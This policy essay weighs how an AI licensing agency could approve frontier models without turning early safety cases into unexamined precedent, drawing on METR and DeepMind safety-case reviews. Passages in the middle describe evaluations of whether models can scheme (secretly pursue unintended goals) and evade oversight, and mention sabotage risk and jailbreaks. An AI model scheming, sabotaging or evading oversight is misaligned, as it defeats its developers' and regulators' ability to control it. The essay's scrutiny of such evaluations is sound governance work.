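One published review shows that AI developers' safety arguments still need to improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. The models may still have been safe, but an agency that had accepted the report would have made a weak argument into a precedent.

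Inexperience was one of Justice Murphy's three reasons for letting agencies proceed case by case. It supports making tentative decisions more than it supports applying the first decision to everyone else. Buhl and colleagues even suggested that regulators might wait to use safety cases until they could tell developers more clearly what they expected.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases should become fixed requirements. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning them into "hard standards" where appropriate, because hard standards are more objective and make regulators more accountable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that a safety case should keep changing throughout a system's life, and that rigid standards remove the flexibility that justifies using a safety case. If the agency refused Developer B only because of the 400-hour figure, it would have created a hard standard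 without first deciding whether to adopt one.

### Flexible rules

Much of the case for approvals is an argument against detailed rules. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to specific rules for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more than regulators, and only a handful of companies would have to bear the cost. These reasons may be right, but they do not show that an agency should avoid public comment, since it can take comments on a flexible rule too.

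For example, a rule could require independent testers, enough time for them to find serious failures, and an explanation of why the testing was sufficient. It would not need to specify a number of hours, so Developer B could still argue for 250. Outsiders would also have had a chance to criticize the requirement before the agency applied it to anyone.

A flexible rule has the drawback of leaving the hardest decisions for later. The agency would still have to decide in Developer A's case how much time was enough, and other applicants would still copy its answer.

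### What the agency misses by hearing one developer

The first applicant supplies the test results and also decides what the safety case has to prove. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: it would have to be as good as the best humans at evading oversight, and it would have to understand its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

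In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers challenge the first step of this argument, which decided what DeepMind had to test. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got past ordinary checks and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had been hiding anything. The accident suggests that severe harm may take less skill than DeepMind assumed, though it does not show that a model could do the same thing on purpose.

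The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. If an agency had accepted the same argument in a confidential first approval, later applicants might have learned of it through their lawyers or the agency's staff, but the reviewers could not have read it.

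An agency could hire outside experts to write a "risk case" against each model, as Clymer and colleagues propose, so that it hears both sides, much as in a trial. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have already rejected risk cases. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is only weak evidence against using the two together. Staffing doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle either. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round, which an agency could staff if it received only a few applications a year.

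Independence may be harder to secure. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The testers who spent 400 hours on Developer A's model, though described as independent, might have worked on similar terms.

Even a good critic would not replace the people who are absent. Rivals may know better ways to test a model, and outside researchers may know a new way around a safeguard. The public has a different kind of claim to be heard, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and no test can settle that. The DeepMind reviewers quote a passage in which DeepMind wrote that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is up to society. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, rather than individual companies, sets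 the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

A rulemaking might not bring in many new participants. Buhl and colleagues point out that industry could lobby more easily over a rulemaking than over the review of a safety case. Ziosi and colleagues add that only a few well-resourced organizations can evaluate frontier models rigorously, so the comments on testing methods might come mostly from companies the agency already hears from. That objection is fair for the 400 hours but less persuasive for acceptable risk, because people can object to a risk they would bear without being able to evaluate a model.

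Secrecy is a problem under either procedure because some of the evidence should stay secret. A safety case may explain how testers got dangerous biological advice out of a model, or how the company guards its weights. A rulemaking would not make those details public, but the agency would have to publish a general requirement and defend it against criticism. If the agency instead approved models confidentially, it could keep the requirement secret along with the evidence.

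The last objection is that early choices are hard to undo. Legally, an agency can drop a precedent more easily than a rule, but companies may ask for approvals that also cover future models. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of the sabotage risk from two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This saves work if the later models are similar, but if an agency accepted such a claim, its first approval could cover models that nobody had built yet.

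Applicants can also copy an argument faster than before. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems can produce safety documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands them, while developers are under pressure to release quickly. Applicants could use a successful safety case as a template for such documents. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether the people responsible for a decision can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They have designed such checks but have not yet tested them.

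### Publishing reasons and inviting briefs

Congress or the agency could keep individual approvals and still open the process to more people. The easiest way is to publish the reasons for each approval with the sensitive parts removed. METR did something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside four AI companies. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers know whether they are missing anything important.

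An AI agency could attach the same kind of statement to its approval of Developer A. If secret evidence did matter, the agency could describe how it affected the decision and let trusted outsiders examine it. Such outside review already happens voluntarily. For a review published in March 2026, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and publicly discussed the company's redactions.

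Publication would take some of the agency's time, mainly in arguments with Developer A over what to remove. Detailed reasons might also help attackers, or let developers train their models to pass a known test. And the reasons would be published too late to change the decision.

The agency could hear from outsiders earlier by separating the general question from the confidential application. It might ask the public how to measure adversarial testing and how much is enough, without revealing anything about Developer A. The National Labor Relations Board sometimes invites briefs in this way. Clymer and colleagues recommend another model, the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside experts deliberate and formally vote. The public can often take part, and discussions that do not involve trade secrets go on the public record.

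Inviting briefs might delay the first approval by a month or two, which Developer A would not like, but a rulemaking would take much longer. The larger problem is that people would have to write about testing in general without seeing the evidence in front of the agency. Unlike in a rulemaking, the APA also would not require the agency to respond to their main points, although Congress could add that duty.

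### Limiting what an early approval can do

The agency could also declare that its first few approvals are not precedents. It could then approve Developer A without committing itself to 400 hours, and it would have to justify any refusal of Developer B on B's own evidence.

An agency that disowns its early decisions makes its later ones harder to predict. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a frontier model cleared, and that the administration itself did not seem to know. Disowning early decisions could prompt the same complaint, and it also carries a legal risk. Mark and Scher write that if courts treat the release of a model as speech, a licensing system may need clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and access to the courts. An agency with neither rules nor precedents would struggle to show that it had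 clear standards.

Nor would the declaration stop applicants from copying whatever worked for Developer A, as drone companies did with the FAA's early exemptions.

Expiry dates address the separate problem that safety cases go out of date. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system for a limited period and require a new assessment to extend it. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example and also suggest updates after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. Two years now looks long. When Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered events only up to mid-July, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called even that gap "quite a while".

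Short-term approvals mean more work for the agency and more uncertainty for customers who build products on the model. They may also outlast their expiry dates, because under section 558 of the APA, a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on a timely renewal application. If the developer has already published the model's weights, an expiry date does very little, because other people will have copies.

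An expiry date on the approval also does not change the standard. When Developer A's approval runs out, the agency can renew it and cite the same 400 hours. Congress could prevent that by making the reasoning expire too, so that after a year, say, the agency could not rely on its decision about Developer A without explaining again why the figure still made sense. Outsiders would still be left out unless the agency opened its renewals to comment.

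### Requiring a rule by a deadline

Congress could instead treat individual approvals as a temporary stage. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mainly with broad principles and close oversight, then probably becoming more rule-based over time. They say this depends on several assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and that many safety practices are still new. If those conditions change, the argument for flexibility weakens.

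The agency could write the rules in stages. Buhl and colleagues suggest using safety cases to identify good practices at the frontier, then turning those practices into rules for later systems of similar ability. The newest models would still go through individual review. The agency could also start with the risks it understands best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence on some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence on others comes from modeling, laboratory studies and theory.

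The drone exemptions led to a general rule in less than two years, but Congress had told the FAA to write one. An AI agency with no such instruction might never write one. A statute could require a proposed rule after five approvals or two years, whichever came first. Counting developers would be better than counting approvals, since two companies could easily account for the first five approved models.

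Agencies often miss deadlines, so the statute would need to set a consequence if this agency does not propose the rule on time. It could bar the agency from citing earlier approvals against new applicants until it proposes the rule. That would be milder than stopping all approvals, which would be a mistake because it would punish the companies still waiting.

A deadline has drawbacks even if the agency meets it. The rulemaking would take staff away from reviewing models, and it might still lock in a bad measure, although Congress could require the agency to review the rule every year or two. The public would also comment late, when several developers might already have met the 400-hour standard and want to keep it.

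The agency could address some questions before testing methods improve. It could take comments on acceptable risk before its first approval, while leaving testing requirements to individual cases for the first two years. The resulting risk threshold would be rough, since Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical estimates of AI risk can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but it would still be better than one taken from Developer A's safety case.
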